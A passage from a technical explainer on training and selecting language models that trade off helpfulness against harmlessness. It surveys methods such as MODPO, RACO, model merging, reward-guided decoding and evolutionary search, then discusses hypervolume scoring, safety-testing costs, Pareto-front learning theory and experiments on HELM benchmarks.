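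The other reply is to impose hard limits first and cover only the models that meet them. But the same tolerance still applies among those models. If the limit on harmful compliance and the tolerance are both 0.02, a model with a rate of 0.02 can replace one with a rate of 0.001. The developer can prevent this by dividing the rate by the limit, so that a tolerance of 0.02 allows a difference of only 0.0004 in the original rate.

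Both replies require a benchmark for the severe harm, but the hospital's developer has none for leaks of patients' records. If the model least likely to leak those records lies on a steep part of the front, the developer may drop it before the forty test conversations begin.

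## How is a spread of language models trained?

A developer must produce a set of models before it can remove some of them. It can set the balance between harms during training, by combining models after training, or while a model is generating an answer. Setting the balance later reduces the resources needed to produce each extra trade-off, but not those needed to test it. Most of the experiments balance only helpfulness and harmlessness and score both with reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate an answer.

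### One training run for each weighting

The simplest way to get ten trade-offs is to choose ten weightings and train a model for each. Recent methods mostly build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), the technique Plaut used, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Let $d$ be the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the better answer, minus the same change for the worse answer. DPO minimises the average of

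$$-\log \sigma(\beta d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. A developer with preference data for both helpfulness and harmlessness can calculate this loss for each and minimise a weighted sum.

MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the weight inside a single loss instead. As Tsoi and Dönmez describe it, the developer first trains a reward model for harmlessness. For each pair of answers with a helpfulness label, $m$ is the harmlessness reward of the more helpful answer minus that of the less helpful one. MODPO then minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(z)$, with

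$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big).$$

The weight $w$ is the share given to helpfulness. At $w=1$ the term with $m$ disappears, which leaves ordinary DPO on helpfulness. The formula is undefined at $w=0$, so Tsoi and Dönmez use a model trained only on harmlessness there.

A short calculation shows what the weight does in between. Suppose people prefer the more helpful answer with probability $\sigma(h)$, so that $h$ measures how much more helpful it is. The average loss is then lowest at $z=h$, which rearranges to

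$$\beta d = w h + (1-w)\,m.$$

Training therefore shifts the model towards whichever answer has the higher weighted sum of the two qualities. If one answer is more helpful by 2 and less harmless by 1, $\beta d$ is 0.5 at $w=0.5$ and the model becomes more likely to give that answer. The model becomes less likely to give it when $w$ is below $1/3$. At $w=0.2$, for example, $\beta d$ is −0.4.

The harmlessness reward model needs training only once, but each new weight requires another run. These studies use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter, so a family of models can be stored compactly as one large model and a set of small adapters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train, instead of 16.8 million.

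Training on a weighted sum can also work badly when the objectives conflict, because a step that lowers the sum may make one of them worse. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RACO, to reduce this problem. At each step, RACO calculates the direction that would lower the weighted sum fastest, then adds a correction of limited size that favours the objective with the least to gain. Without a further restriction, the correction can overshoot. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gave most of its emphasis to the objective the user cared less about. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective.

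They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters at five weightings, with one run for each. One task was to write summaries that were both good and short, using 92,858 pairs of summaries. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods they compared improved the quality of Llama 3.1's summaries, but only RACO also made them more concise. Results on safety were more mixed. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than those of rival methods but considerably more helpful, so a developer who wants one very cautious model in the spread might prefer a rival's. When GPT-5.1 compared the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first, RACO won less than half of the comparisons in some settings and more than three quarters in others.

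Chen and colleagues also prove that any point where RACO settles is one where ordinary training on the weighted sum could have settled. Any advantage must come from reaching a better one of these points, or reaching it sooner. RACO improves the individual models in a spread, but each model still needs its own training run.

Some methods for conflicting objectives produce a single model rather than a spread. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a reinforcement learning method that seeks one Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the model would improve every objective. PAMA scores each answer by its advantage, meaning how much better the answer did than expected, and counts negative advantages as zero. In the simplified form the paper analyses, the combined signal is the smallest advantage on any objective, so an answer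 that is no better than expected on harmlessness contributes nothing to training, however helpful it is. PAMA can train a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, but the user supplies no weights and so can't control which trade-off results. A developer who wants to hedge would need another way to reach the rest of the Pareto front.

### Merging models instead of training more

In 2023, Rame and colleagues proposed Rewarded Soups, which needs only one training run for each quality. The developer trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness from the same starting point, then averages their parameters. Putting 70% of the weight on the first model should give a compromise that favors helpfulness, and other percentages give other models without further training. This can work because the parameters of models fine-tuned from the same start often stay close enough that their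 averages also perform well. However, the procedure does not include a test of how each averaged model behaves.

Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well merging can fill the gaps between models trained at different weights. They trained Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023, with MODPO on 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This produced the six models mentioned earlier, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They treated 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as targets that a user might ask for later. For each target, they compared a model trained directly at that weight with two shortcuts: using the trained model with the nearest weight, and merging the adapters of the two models on either side.

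The table gives average scores on 700 test cases, with helpfulness first and harm second. Higher helpfulness and lower harm are better. Across the six original models, helpfulness ranges from −2.24 to 8.48 and harm from −2.37 to 13.20.

| Target weight | Trained directly | Nearest trained model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −2.24, −2.37 | −0.90, −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 0.99, 2.10 | 1.41, 4.37 |
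| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 2.42, 5.82 | 3.51, 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 4.47, 9.86 | 5.09, 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 5.80, 11.76 | 6.81, 12.42 |

Neither using the nearest trained model nor merging models reliably matched direct training. When the target of 0.5 is excluded, the nearest of six trained models differed from the directly trained one by an average of 1.06 on helpfulness and 2.32 on harm. Merged models differed by 1.11 and 1.18. With only three trained models to choose from (0, 0.5 and 1), the nearest differed by 2.01 and 2.79. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in five of ten comparisons for merging and two of ten for the nearest of six models. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the models are equivalent.

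The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nearest-model method. Every target lies halfway between two trained weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez broke ties by taking the lower weight, so the "nearest" model was always the more cautious neighbour. Based on the published scores, taking the higher weight would have given an average gap of about 2.1 on helpfulness but only 0.78 on harm, which is smaller than the gap for merging. They also tested merging only at the midpoint, so the study doesn't show how well it works for a target of 0.25.

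A larger problem is that the directly trained models aren't always better. The model trained at 0.7 is less helpful and more harmful than the one trained at 0.6, and the same is true of 0.9 compared with 0.8 and of 0.1 compared with 0.2. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so nobody can tell how much of this is luck. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test cases but not for differences between training runs.

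Only losses matter for hedging, as with Pareto distance, and the shortcuts do well by that standard here. For each directly trained model, one of the original six is at most 1.04 points worse on either score. Adding the five merged models reduces the largest loss to 0.15 points. A developer who needs the exact behaviour of a particular weight should still train at that weight, as Tsoi and Dönmez advise, but one who only wants good trade-offs might not need to. This conclusion is based on average scores from one set of runs.

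### One model for every preference

Another approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as an input, in the form of a preference vector such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. Navon and Shamsian's network did much the same for smaller problems, and in 2024 several groups adapted the idea to language models. Some wrote the preferences into the prompt, while Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, used them to change the model's parameters.

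The training program usually draws a random preference vector at each step, calculates the loss for each quality and combines the losses using the vector's entries as weights. It updates the same parameters whichever vector it drew, so what the model learns at one preference can help at others, but a single model also has to represent every trade-off.

Later work applied the same idea to a small reward model instead of the main model. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, start from a written description of each quality, such as a sentence saying that answers should avoid offensive or harmful content. They convert each description into a vector and average the vectors using the user's weights. If $v$ is the result and $u$ is a layer's output before adjustment, the adjusted output is

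$$\tilde u = \big(1+\gamma(v)\big)\odot u + \eta(v),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the functions $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are learned in training. The preferences therefore amplify, weaken or shift features that all the qualities share. An earlier method, PARM (2025), kept separate parameters for each quality, which Xie and colleagues argue can mix up features that belong to different qualities.

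### Steering the model as it writes

UniARM leaves the main model unchanged and uses the reward model to adjust its choice of each word or word fragment (token). If $\pi_0$ gives the main model's probabilities for the next token and $\pi_v$ gives the reward model's, the system draws the token with probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\text{token}) \times \pi_v(\text{token})^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose an answer to a risky request can begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", and the main model gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Under a cautious preference, the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If $\beta$ is 1, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each word gives 0.12 and 0.32. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the answer begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time.

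In 2024, MOD combined the predictions of several fully trained models, one for each quality. GenARM (2025) instead used small reward models to steer one frozen main model, and PARM reduced the reward models to one. UniARM also uses a single reward model and improves how it responds to preferences. Small reward models can also steer a much larger model that would be expensive to retrain. For example, Xie and colleagues used reward models based on Alpaca-7B to steer a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca.

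A model's answers don't always change smoothly with the preference weights. Xie and colleagues show how answers to one offensive question change as the weight moves from helpfulness to harmlessness, and they criticise PARM for its irregular scores. But in the same example, UniARM's helpfulness score rises from −0.36 to 2.67 as the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The average over many questions could still change smoothly, but the example shows that a user can't predict the answer to a given request from the weights alone.

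*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to combine the rewards. In the method, CAGE, each quality is a player in a game, and the players offer the language model incentives to choose certain tokens. A player can offer at most the reward it gives a token, multiplied by the user's weight for that quality. The model then shifts its probabilities towards tokens with large total incentives.

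Each player's payoff is the weighted reward it gets from the model's choices minus the incentives it provides. A player may therefore offer less if the others already favour the same token. For each token of the answer, the program takes the 50 most likely candidates and recalculates every player's best offer until the offers stop changing. The authors prove that the outcome maximises the weighted sum of rewards minus penalties for moving away from the original model, so the user's weights still matter. They call CAGE training-free, but it needs a trained reward model for each quality, and their experiments take these from GenARM.

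### Evolving a population

The methods so far need the developer or the user to set weights for the objectives, but an evolutionary search can look for different trade-offs without them. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) started with 32 random LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and ran the search for 50 generations. In each generation, the program scored every adapter for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It favoured adapters that no other adapter dominated and, among equals, those with the most distinctive scores. It then made new adapters by adding random changes and sometimes averaging two parents.

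The program also kept an archive, which divides the range of each score into ten intervals and so has 1,000 cells. Each cell holds at most one adapter, and a new adapter replaces the current one only if it dominates it. Any adapter the search has visited is therefore at most 0.1 better, on any score, than the one the archive holds for its cell. The final archives held 187 adapters on average, although by the earlier grid argument at most 100 are needed to cover them at a tolerance of 0.1. Some archived adapters may be dominated by others, since the program compares a new adapter only with the one in its own cell.

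The archive contained a wide range of trade-offs. Some adapters scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while others scored 0.72 for helpfulness and above 0.95 for harmlessness. Guo and colleagues repeated the search 30 times, far more than is usual in this field. They divided test prompts into 50 groups and measured coverage, the share of groups on which a method was more than 60% accurate. This measure is unrelated to t-covers. EvoPref's median coverage was 82.5%, against 70.0% for ORPO, a standard training method given the same computing budget. ORPO produces only one model, so part of the difference may come from having more models to choose from. The next-best evolutionary method reached 78.2%.

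The safest adapter in Guo and colleagues' archive gave safe answers to 93.8% of 500 adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO. Llama Guard, the classifier that rated these answers, had also scored harmlessness during the search, so some of the gain may reflect adaptation to the classifier. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, the adapter scored 91.2% and ORPO 86.4%.

### Scoring a front by its hypervolume

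Researchers usually compare spreads of models by their hypervolume. With two risks, this is the area of all points that at least one model matches or beats, bounded by a reference point that marks the worst results to count. With three risks, it is a volume. A spread's hypervolume grows if its models improve or if it gains a model that none of the others dominates.

In the earlier four-model example, A, B and C have risks of (0.05, 0.40), (0.12, 0.15) and (0.35, 0.04). With a reference point of (1, 1), their combined area splits into three strips:

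$$0.07\times0.60 + 0.23\times0.85 + 0.65\times0.96 \approx 0.862.$$

B and C alone have an area of 0.820, or 95% of the total. But without A, the lowest rate of harmful compliance a user can get is 12% instead of 5%. A set can therefore have a high hypervolume without covering every trade-off. A very good model in the middle of the front can account for most of the area even if the set has no model suitable for cases where the harm is severe.

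The choice of reference point can also change which set scores higher. With a reference point of (1, 1), A and C together score 0.804, while A and B score 0.790. With a reference point of (0.5, 0.5), A and B score higher, at 0.140 compared with 0.099 for A and C.

Hypervolumes are hard to compare across studies, as the published scores show. Both studies in the table steered Alpaca-7B and took their prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. A higher hypervolume is better.

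| Method | UniARM study | CAGE study |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 68.54 | not tested |
| MOD | 88.73 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 97.68 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 108.95 | 102.64 |
| UniARM | 129.16 | not tested |
| CAGE | not tested | 261.26 |

The three methods that appear in both studies rank in opposite orders. The studies differ in their training settings and in the preferences they tried, so CAGE's higher score doesn't show that it beats UniARM. Chen and colleagues overstate CAGE's lead as an improvement of more than 200%, when the rise from 114.05 to 261.26 is 129%. When they added humour as a third quality and used a different base model, CAGE scored only slightly higher than GenARM, at 7.26 to 7.17, and GenARM did better on trade-offs between harmlessness and humour alone.

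Both studies also report the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of the rewards, using the user's weights, averaged over preferences. It is meant to show whether the system follows the user's preferences, but a system that ignored them could still score well if its rewards were high enough. The mean inner product and hypervolume can also rank systems differently. In the UniARM study, GenARM beats MOD on hypervolume but has a lower mean inner product (1.78 versus 2.36).

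Neither number gives much information about several kinds of harm, because "harmlessness" in these experiments is usually one score from one reward model, which doesn't separate harmful compliance from obeying injected instructions or leaking data. The scoring also isn't fully independent of training. In Xie and colleagues' study, reward models label the training pairs and then grade the results, so a method can score higher by learning the reward models' biases. A developer could replace the reward models with harm benchmarks, but none of these studies trained a spread of models that way and tested it on a kind of harm left out of training.

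### What each extra model costs

The table shows roughly what each method requires to give a developer ten trade-offs between two qualities. A model pass is one calculation by a language model or a reward model, and the number of passes per token affects the cost of running the service.

| Method | Training | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or RACO | 10 runs | 1 |
| MODPO | 1 reward model and 10 runs | 1 |
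| Rewarded Soups | 2 runs | 1 |
| Panacea | 1 run | 1 |
| GenARM | 2 reward models | 3 |
| CAGE | 2 reward models | 3, plus solving the game |
| UniARM | 1 reward model | 2 |
| EvoPref | 1 search | 1 |

Training takes a moderate amount of compute at this scale. EvoPref's search used 48 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Tsoi and Dönmez used about 1,252 GPU-hours for their whole project, including the experiments on predicting conflict, and 267 of those went to generating and scoring answers. The largest models would take far more compute to train, which makes steering with a small reward model more attractive. But steering requires extra passes for every answer. In a test with three qualities, GenARM took 18.6 seconds to generate 128 tokens and UniARM took 8.7. A busy service could eventually use more compute on the extra passes than it saved on training.

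Models that share a base need little extra storage. UniARM's reward model for three qualities has 6.29 million trained parameters, which take up about 13 megabytes at two bytes each. A hundred adapters of that size would need less than a tenth of the space of one complete 7-billion-parameter model.

Safety testing, however, has to cover each model a customer might receive, and none of these studies estimates how much testing that requires. In the earlier example of leaked patient data, the developer needed 230 conversations without a leak to show with 90% confidence that one model's rate was below 1%. With the simplest correction for multiple tests, the developer would need 468 conversations per model, or 5,148 in all, to have the same confidence about eleven models at once. An archive of 187 models would need about 140,000.

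Merged and steered models still need to be tested, since every setting of the weights can behave differently. Even if a merged model's average scores fall between those of two tested models, its rate of leaks may not. Guo and colleagues say that users of EvoPref need to inspect the models in the archive before deploying them. Chen and colleagues tested the models from the RACO experiments and released only those they found to be safe.

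A developer can save money by first narrowing the set with cheap automatic benchmarks, then running the expensive tests only on the models that remain. If the system has a continuous dial, the developer can limit customers to a few tested positions. Otherwise a customer could turn the dial towards helpfulness and get a less safe model that nobody has tested.

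## How much data does it take to learn the trade-offs?

A developer can only estimate the Pareto front, because each benchmark has a finite number of cases. In *Hedging on the Frontier*, Wegel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the benchmark risks are known exactly, but a developer with small benchmarks can't make that assumption. With enough data, the developer won't miss a good trade-off by much, but bad trade-offs can still look good.

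In the four-model example, B dominates D. B's true rates are 0.12 for harmful compliance and 0.15 for over-refusal, while D's are 0.20 and 0.22. Suppose the developer tests each model on its own random sample of 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. B might give eight harmful answers and D only seven, which would make D look Pareto-optimal. D beats B on at least one of the two measures in roughly one test in four. With 500 requests of each kind, this happens about once in 500 tests.

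### A guarantee for every trade-off at once

Learning the whole front means finding a good model for every trade-off, using the same data for all of them. In their 2025 paper, Wegel and colleagues define this with a family $\mathcal{S}$ of scalarisations, such as all weighted sums. An algorithm receives the data and returns one model $\hat g_s$ for each scalarisation $s$. It succeeds if

$$\Pr\Big(\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S}:\ s(\mathbf{R}(\hat g_s)) \le \min_g s(\mathbf{R}(g)) + \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

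where $\mathbf{R}(g)$ is the list of $g$'s risks, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. (They apply $s$ to each risk's gap above the lowest achievable value.) Because "for every $s$" is inside the probability, the developer can look at all the models, choose any of them, and still rely on the guarantee. A separate 95% guarantee for each of 100 weightings would be much weaker, since at least one of them could fail on every sample.

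Súkeník and Lampert show that a guarantee for single measures carries over to several at little cost. Suppose that, for one measure, every model's estimated risk is within $C$ of its true risk with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $K$ measures, the developer allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/K$, and then all the estimates are accurate together with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $M$ models and $n$ random test cases per benchmark, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

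$$C = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KM/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 18 models, three measures and 90% confidence, each benchmark needs about 5,600 cases to get every estimate within 0.025. One measure would need about 4,700, so the other two add less than a fifth. The formula is conservative, but it shows that the guarantee is loose for small benchmarks. With 300 cases, as in the InjecAgent audit, the margin $C$ is 0.11.

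If every risk estimate is within $C$ of its true value, so is every weighted average of the estimates. The model with the lowest estimated weighted average is therefore at most $2C$ worse than the best model, whatever the weights. Súkeník and Lampert prove a similar bound for many other scalarisations, including the worst-case rule. The bound holds for all of them at once, so a developer can try a thousand weightings on the same data without weakening it. The earlier guarantee from Cortes and colleagues got weaker as the set of possible weights grew.

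### Good models survive, but so do some bad ones

Súkeník and Lampert also show that every truly Pareto-optimal model $g$ has a close substitute among the models that look Pareto-optimal on the sample. Either $g$ itself looks Pareto-optimal, or some other model $f$ does and has estimated risks no higher than $g$'s on any measure. Each estimate is within $C$ of the truth, so $f$'s true risks are at most $2C$ above $g$'s. A developer who keeps every model that looks Pareto-optimal therefore gives up at most $2C$ on any measure.

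The reverse isn't true in general, because a model can look Pareto-optimal and be far worse than every truly Pareto-optimal model. In Súkeník and Lampert's counterexample, the task is to predict random coin flips at points along a line, using functions that switch between "heads" and "tails". The functions are judged on their number of switches, which is known exactly, and their error rate. Every function is wrong half the time, so the truly Pareto-optimal functions are the two that never switch. But on a training sample, each extra switch lets a function fit a few more of the flips, so functions with many switches look Pareto-optimal.

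A safety team could make the same mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that it trains 20 versions of a model, each of which refuses more harmless requests than the one before. All 20 have a true rate of complying with harmful requests of 10%, so the first version dominates the rest. If the team tests each version on a separate sample, any differences in measured harmful compliance are due to chance. As in the earlier calculation for 18 models with unrelated scores, the measured front will then contain more models than it should, about 3.6 on average (ignoring ties) when the true front has one. The team could therefore choose a model that refuses far more harmless requests than the first version and is no safer. A larger sample would shrink the false advantages but wouldn't make them rarer.

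Súkeník and Lampert prove that the reverse does hold if the true front contains a model for every possible ratio between the risks. They don't expect most real problems to meet this condition. It fails for any finite list of models, and whenever the lowest achievable risk on some measure is above zero. They leave open how to tell which apparent optima are false. In a related example from regression, they advise checking the candidates on validation data, and the safety team could do the same with fresh test cases.

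Thinning the list at a tolerance of $2C$ also helps. If B dominates D on the true risks, then B's estimated risks are at most $2C$ above D's, so B covers D on the sample and the developer can drop D. In the example with 20 versions, the first covers all the others. But because the estimates are uncertain, a version that covers another within $2C$ on the sample is guaranteed to cover it only within $4C$ on the true risks.

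### Two coins

A developer who trains models instead of choosing from a list needs labelled cases to learn good compromises, and the number depends on how flexible the models are. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases on which a class of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Under zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, learning every weighted-sum trade-off among $K$ tasks takes on the order of $Kd/\varepsilon^2$ labelled cases. If the developer fixes the number of cases per task in advance, learning just the worst-case model takes about as many, so the other trade-offs need almost no extra data.

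Good compromises may require much more flexible models than the individual tasks do. As So and colleagues point out, being able to drive fast and being able to drive safely doesn't mean being able to do both at once. Wegel and colleagues prove that, under zero-one loss, a developer can't in general save labels by learning the easy tasks first and then working out the compromises from unlabelled cases. Even a learner who already knows the best predictor for every task, and has unlimited unlabelled cases, needs on the order of $Kd/\varepsilon^2$ labelled ones, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the more flexible class.

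Two coins illustrate the reason. The first lands heads with probability $a>1/2$, and the second with probability $b<1/2$. The best prediction is always "heads" for the first coin and "tails" for the second. Suppose the learner must instead make the same prediction for both coins and wants the lowest average error. Predicting "heads" gives an average error of $1-(a+b)/2$, and predicting "tails" gives $(a+b)/2$, so "heads" is better exactly when $a+b>1$.

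| Chance of heads, coin 1 | Chance of heads, coin 2 | Average error of "heads" | Average error of "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The best prediction for each coin is the same in both rows, but the best compromise is different. Someone who knows only the separate predictions can't tell which row applies and has to flip the coins to find out. Detecting a bias of size $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips.

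In the full proof, each of $d$ inputs has its own pair of coins. In each pair, either the first coin is biased towards heads and the second is fair, or the first is fair and the second is biased towards tails. "Heads" is always a best prediction for the first coin and "tails" for the second, so knowing these predictions doesn't reveal which coin is biased. Flips at one input give no information about the others, so the learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips for each of the $d$ inputs. With more than two tasks, the proof divides the tasks into pairs and repeats the argument.

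This is a worst-case result, and it mainly describes how the data requirement grows. The proof establishes a small minimum, about 390 labelled cases per task for two tasks with $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

### Predicting probabilities instead

The difficulty disappears if the learner predicts a probability and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is then 0.6, so anyone who knows the best predictor also knows the bias. For coins with biases of 0.60 and 0.45, the best equal-weight compromise is 0.525, which the learner can calculate from the two biases without more flips.

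In general, let $Y$ be the label of a case $X$ from task $k$, and let $f_k^*$ be the best predictor for that task. The squared-error risk of any model $g$ splits into two parts:

$$R_k(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f_k^*(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f_k^*(X)-g(X))^2\big].$$

The first part is noise that no model can remove. The second is the distance between $g$ and the best predictor, and it doesn't involve the labels. A developer with a good estimate of $f_k^*$ can therefore estimate this distance from unlabelled cases. The same split works for every Bregman loss, meaning a loss of the form

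$$\ell(y,\hat y) = \phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\phi'(\hat y)(y-\hat y)$$

for a smooth, strictly convex function $\phi$. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error, and another choice gives the logistic loss, which is common in training classifiers.

Wegel and colleagues use the split in a method called pseudo-labelling:

1. For each task, fit a simple model to the labelled cases.
2. Use that model to predict labels for a large set of unlabelled cases from the same task. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
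3. For each scalarisation, train a flexible model to be as close as possible to the pseudo-labels of all the tasks, with the scalarisation setting the balance between them.

The unlabelled cases show how common each input is in each task. Suppose two customers share a filter that predicts whether a chat model should answer a request. For a question about dosages, the right prediction is 0.60 for a hospital and 0.45 for a school. If such questions make up 3% of the hospital's requests and 1% of the school's, and both customers have equal weight, the best shared prediction is

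$$\frac{3\times0.60+1\times0.45}{3+1} \approx 0.56.$$

It is closer to the hospital's value because the question matters more often there.

With pseudo-labelling, the number of labelled cases needed depends on $d_H$, the VC dimension of the simple models. Only the number of unlabelled cases depends on $d_G$, the VC dimension of the flexible models, and the general guarantee requires about $Kd_G/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The table compares the number of labelled cases needed for three tasks with $d_H=10$ and $d_G=10{,}000$. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

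| Method | Labelled cases | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labelled cases only | $Kd_G/\varepsilon^2$ | 3 million | 300 million |
| Pseudo-labelling, general guarantee | $Kd_H/\varepsilon^4$ | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| Pseudo-labelling, stronger assumptions | $Kd_H/\varepsilon$ | 300 | 3,000 |

The general guarantee is an improvement only if the flexible class is more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as complex as the simple one. The last row applies only to weighted sums. It also requires, among other things, that the class of flexible models be convex, and classes of neural networks generally aren't.

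Wegel and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling on small artificial problems. In one, the best predictor for each of two tasks was a constant, but a good compromise had to vary with the input. Given 4,096 unlabelled cases per task, pseudo-labelling did well with few labelled cases, while ordinary training needed about as many labelled cases as there were unlabelled ones. When they kept only 32 unlabelled cases for one task and added more for the other, performance eventually stopped improving.

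Pseudo-labelling can fail under zero-one loss, even with unlimited data. In the coin example, the pseudo-labels are all "heads" for the first coin and all "tails" for the second, so the two compromises look equally good whatever the coins' biases are. In one experiment, the method found the right front under zero-one loss but matched its models to the wrong weights. That error matters to a developer who relies on the weights, though it might not matter to one who chooses from the front by testing the models.

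Wegel and colleagues also describe a fix for zero-one loss. The learner first estimates the probability $\theta$ of each label, then weights the pseudo-label by $|2\theta-1|$. With biases of 0.60 and 0.45, "heads" gets a weight of 0.2 and "tails" gets 0.1, so the learner correctly chooses "heads". The fix saves labels only if the probabilities are easier to learn than the compromise.

### Harm benchmarks with few labelled cases

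None of these results comes from harm benchmarks or language models, and Wegel and colleagues leave generative models to future work, so any advice for safety teams is an inference. That advice applies most directly to a filter like the one in the dosage example, because a filter is a classifier.

A team that trains such a filter should probably record how its reviewers split, not just the majority vote. If three of five reviewers would answer a request, the team can label it 0.6. A majority vote would give that request the same label as one that all five would answer, although a compromise between customers may need to treat the two requests differently.

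The team could also use its labelled cases to train a simple classifier for each harm, then apply the classifiers to a large set of logged requests. This is attractive because most services have far more requests than labels. But the team needs unlabelled cases for every harm, and ordinary logs may contain very few injected instructions. The theory also assumes that the simple class contains the best predictor for its task. If a classifier consistently misjudges a harm, its pseudo-labels will repeat the mistake, and more requests won't correct it. This is a concern for harmful compliance, since the two automatic labellers in Al Hasan and Biswas's study produced only weakly correlated rates.

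Pseudo-labelling is unlikely to help with the hospital's new harm. At a leak rate of 10%, the forty test conversations will contain about four leaks, too few to train a reliable classifier. The developer is more likely to succeed by using the forty conversations to choose among existing models.

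## Does the method work on real benchmarks?

On accuracy benchmarks, keeping only the Pareto-optimal models helps when there are few examples of the new task. Wegel and colleagues showed this using published results from HELM and VHELM. There appears to be no similar published test on harm benchmarks, and indirect evidence suggests the method would do less well there.

The HELM results came from version 1.0.0 of HELM Lite, which covers 31 language models and seven tasks. The tasks are science questions (OpenbookQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), legal reasoning (LegalBench), medical exam questions (MedQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and questions about stories (NarrativeQA). Wegel and colleagues removed the GPT-4 models, which were much stronger than the rest, leaving 29. From version 2.0.0 of VHELM, they took nine tasks and 26 models that work with both images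 and text.

The researchers treated one task as new and some of the others as benchmarks, and tested every combination. With three benchmarks, for example, there are 140 combinations on HELM and 504 on VHELM. For each combination, they drew a random sample of examples from the new task and applied four selection rules.

| Rule | Models it considers | Uses examples of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | All | Yes |
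| Front only | Pareto-optimal models | Yes |
| Adaptive | Pareto-optimal models, then others as the sample grows | Yes |
| Worst case | All | No |

The first three rules pick the model with the fewest errors on the sample, and the worst-case rule picks the model whose highest risk on any benchmark is lowest. Wegel and colleagues then used all the new task's examples to calculate the chosen model's excess risk, which is how much worse it does on that task than the best available model. They repeated this with 500 random samples of each size and averaged the results.

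### Small and large samples

With small samples, the front-only and adaptive rules had clearly lower excess risk than ordinary selection, on both collections and for every number of benchmarks. Wegel and colleagues describe the gains as large but report them only in graphs. Ordinary selection does badly because the model that scores best out of 29 on a small sample may have done so by chance.

Having fewer models to compare is probably only part of the explanation. By the earlier formula from Hoeffding's inequality, shrinking a list of 29 models to five reduces the margin of error on the new task by only about 15% (at 90% confidence). The models that drop out are also mostly weak, so a mistaken choice among the rest matters less.

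The advantage shrank as the sample grew, and in some cases ordinary selection did better. The clearest example was HELM with a single benchmark. In nearly every combination, only one model was Pareto-optimal, and it wasn't the best model for the new task. The front-only rule could only pick that model, so more examples couldn't improve its choice.

Ordinary selection is guaranteed to catch up eventually because Wegel and colleagues drew each sample, without replacement, from the same examples they used to calculate the final risk. Once the sample includes every example, ordinary selection picks the best model by definition.

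The adaptive rule reduced the loss at large sample sizes. It considers roughly as many models as there are examples, or all the Pareto-optimal models if they outnumber the examples, and adds the models closest to the front first. With 29 models and at least 29 examples, it considers every model, so it is the same as ordinary selection. A hospital's supplier with forty test conversations and fewer than forty models would get no benefit from the rule, but a misleading front wouldn't harm its selection either.

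### How closely the tasks followed weak monotonicity

Wegel and colleagues also measured how far the data departed from weak monotonicity. They took every pair of models in which the first did at least as well as the second on every benchmark, and found the largest amount by which the first did worse on the new task. This number is zero if weak monotonicity holds exactly. With three benchmarks, its median over all the combinations was close to zero on both HELM and VHELM.

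Some combinations did violate the assumption, and a median gives little information about how badly. A developer with a new task can't tell from the benchmarks alone whether that task is an exception.

### What the experiments don't test

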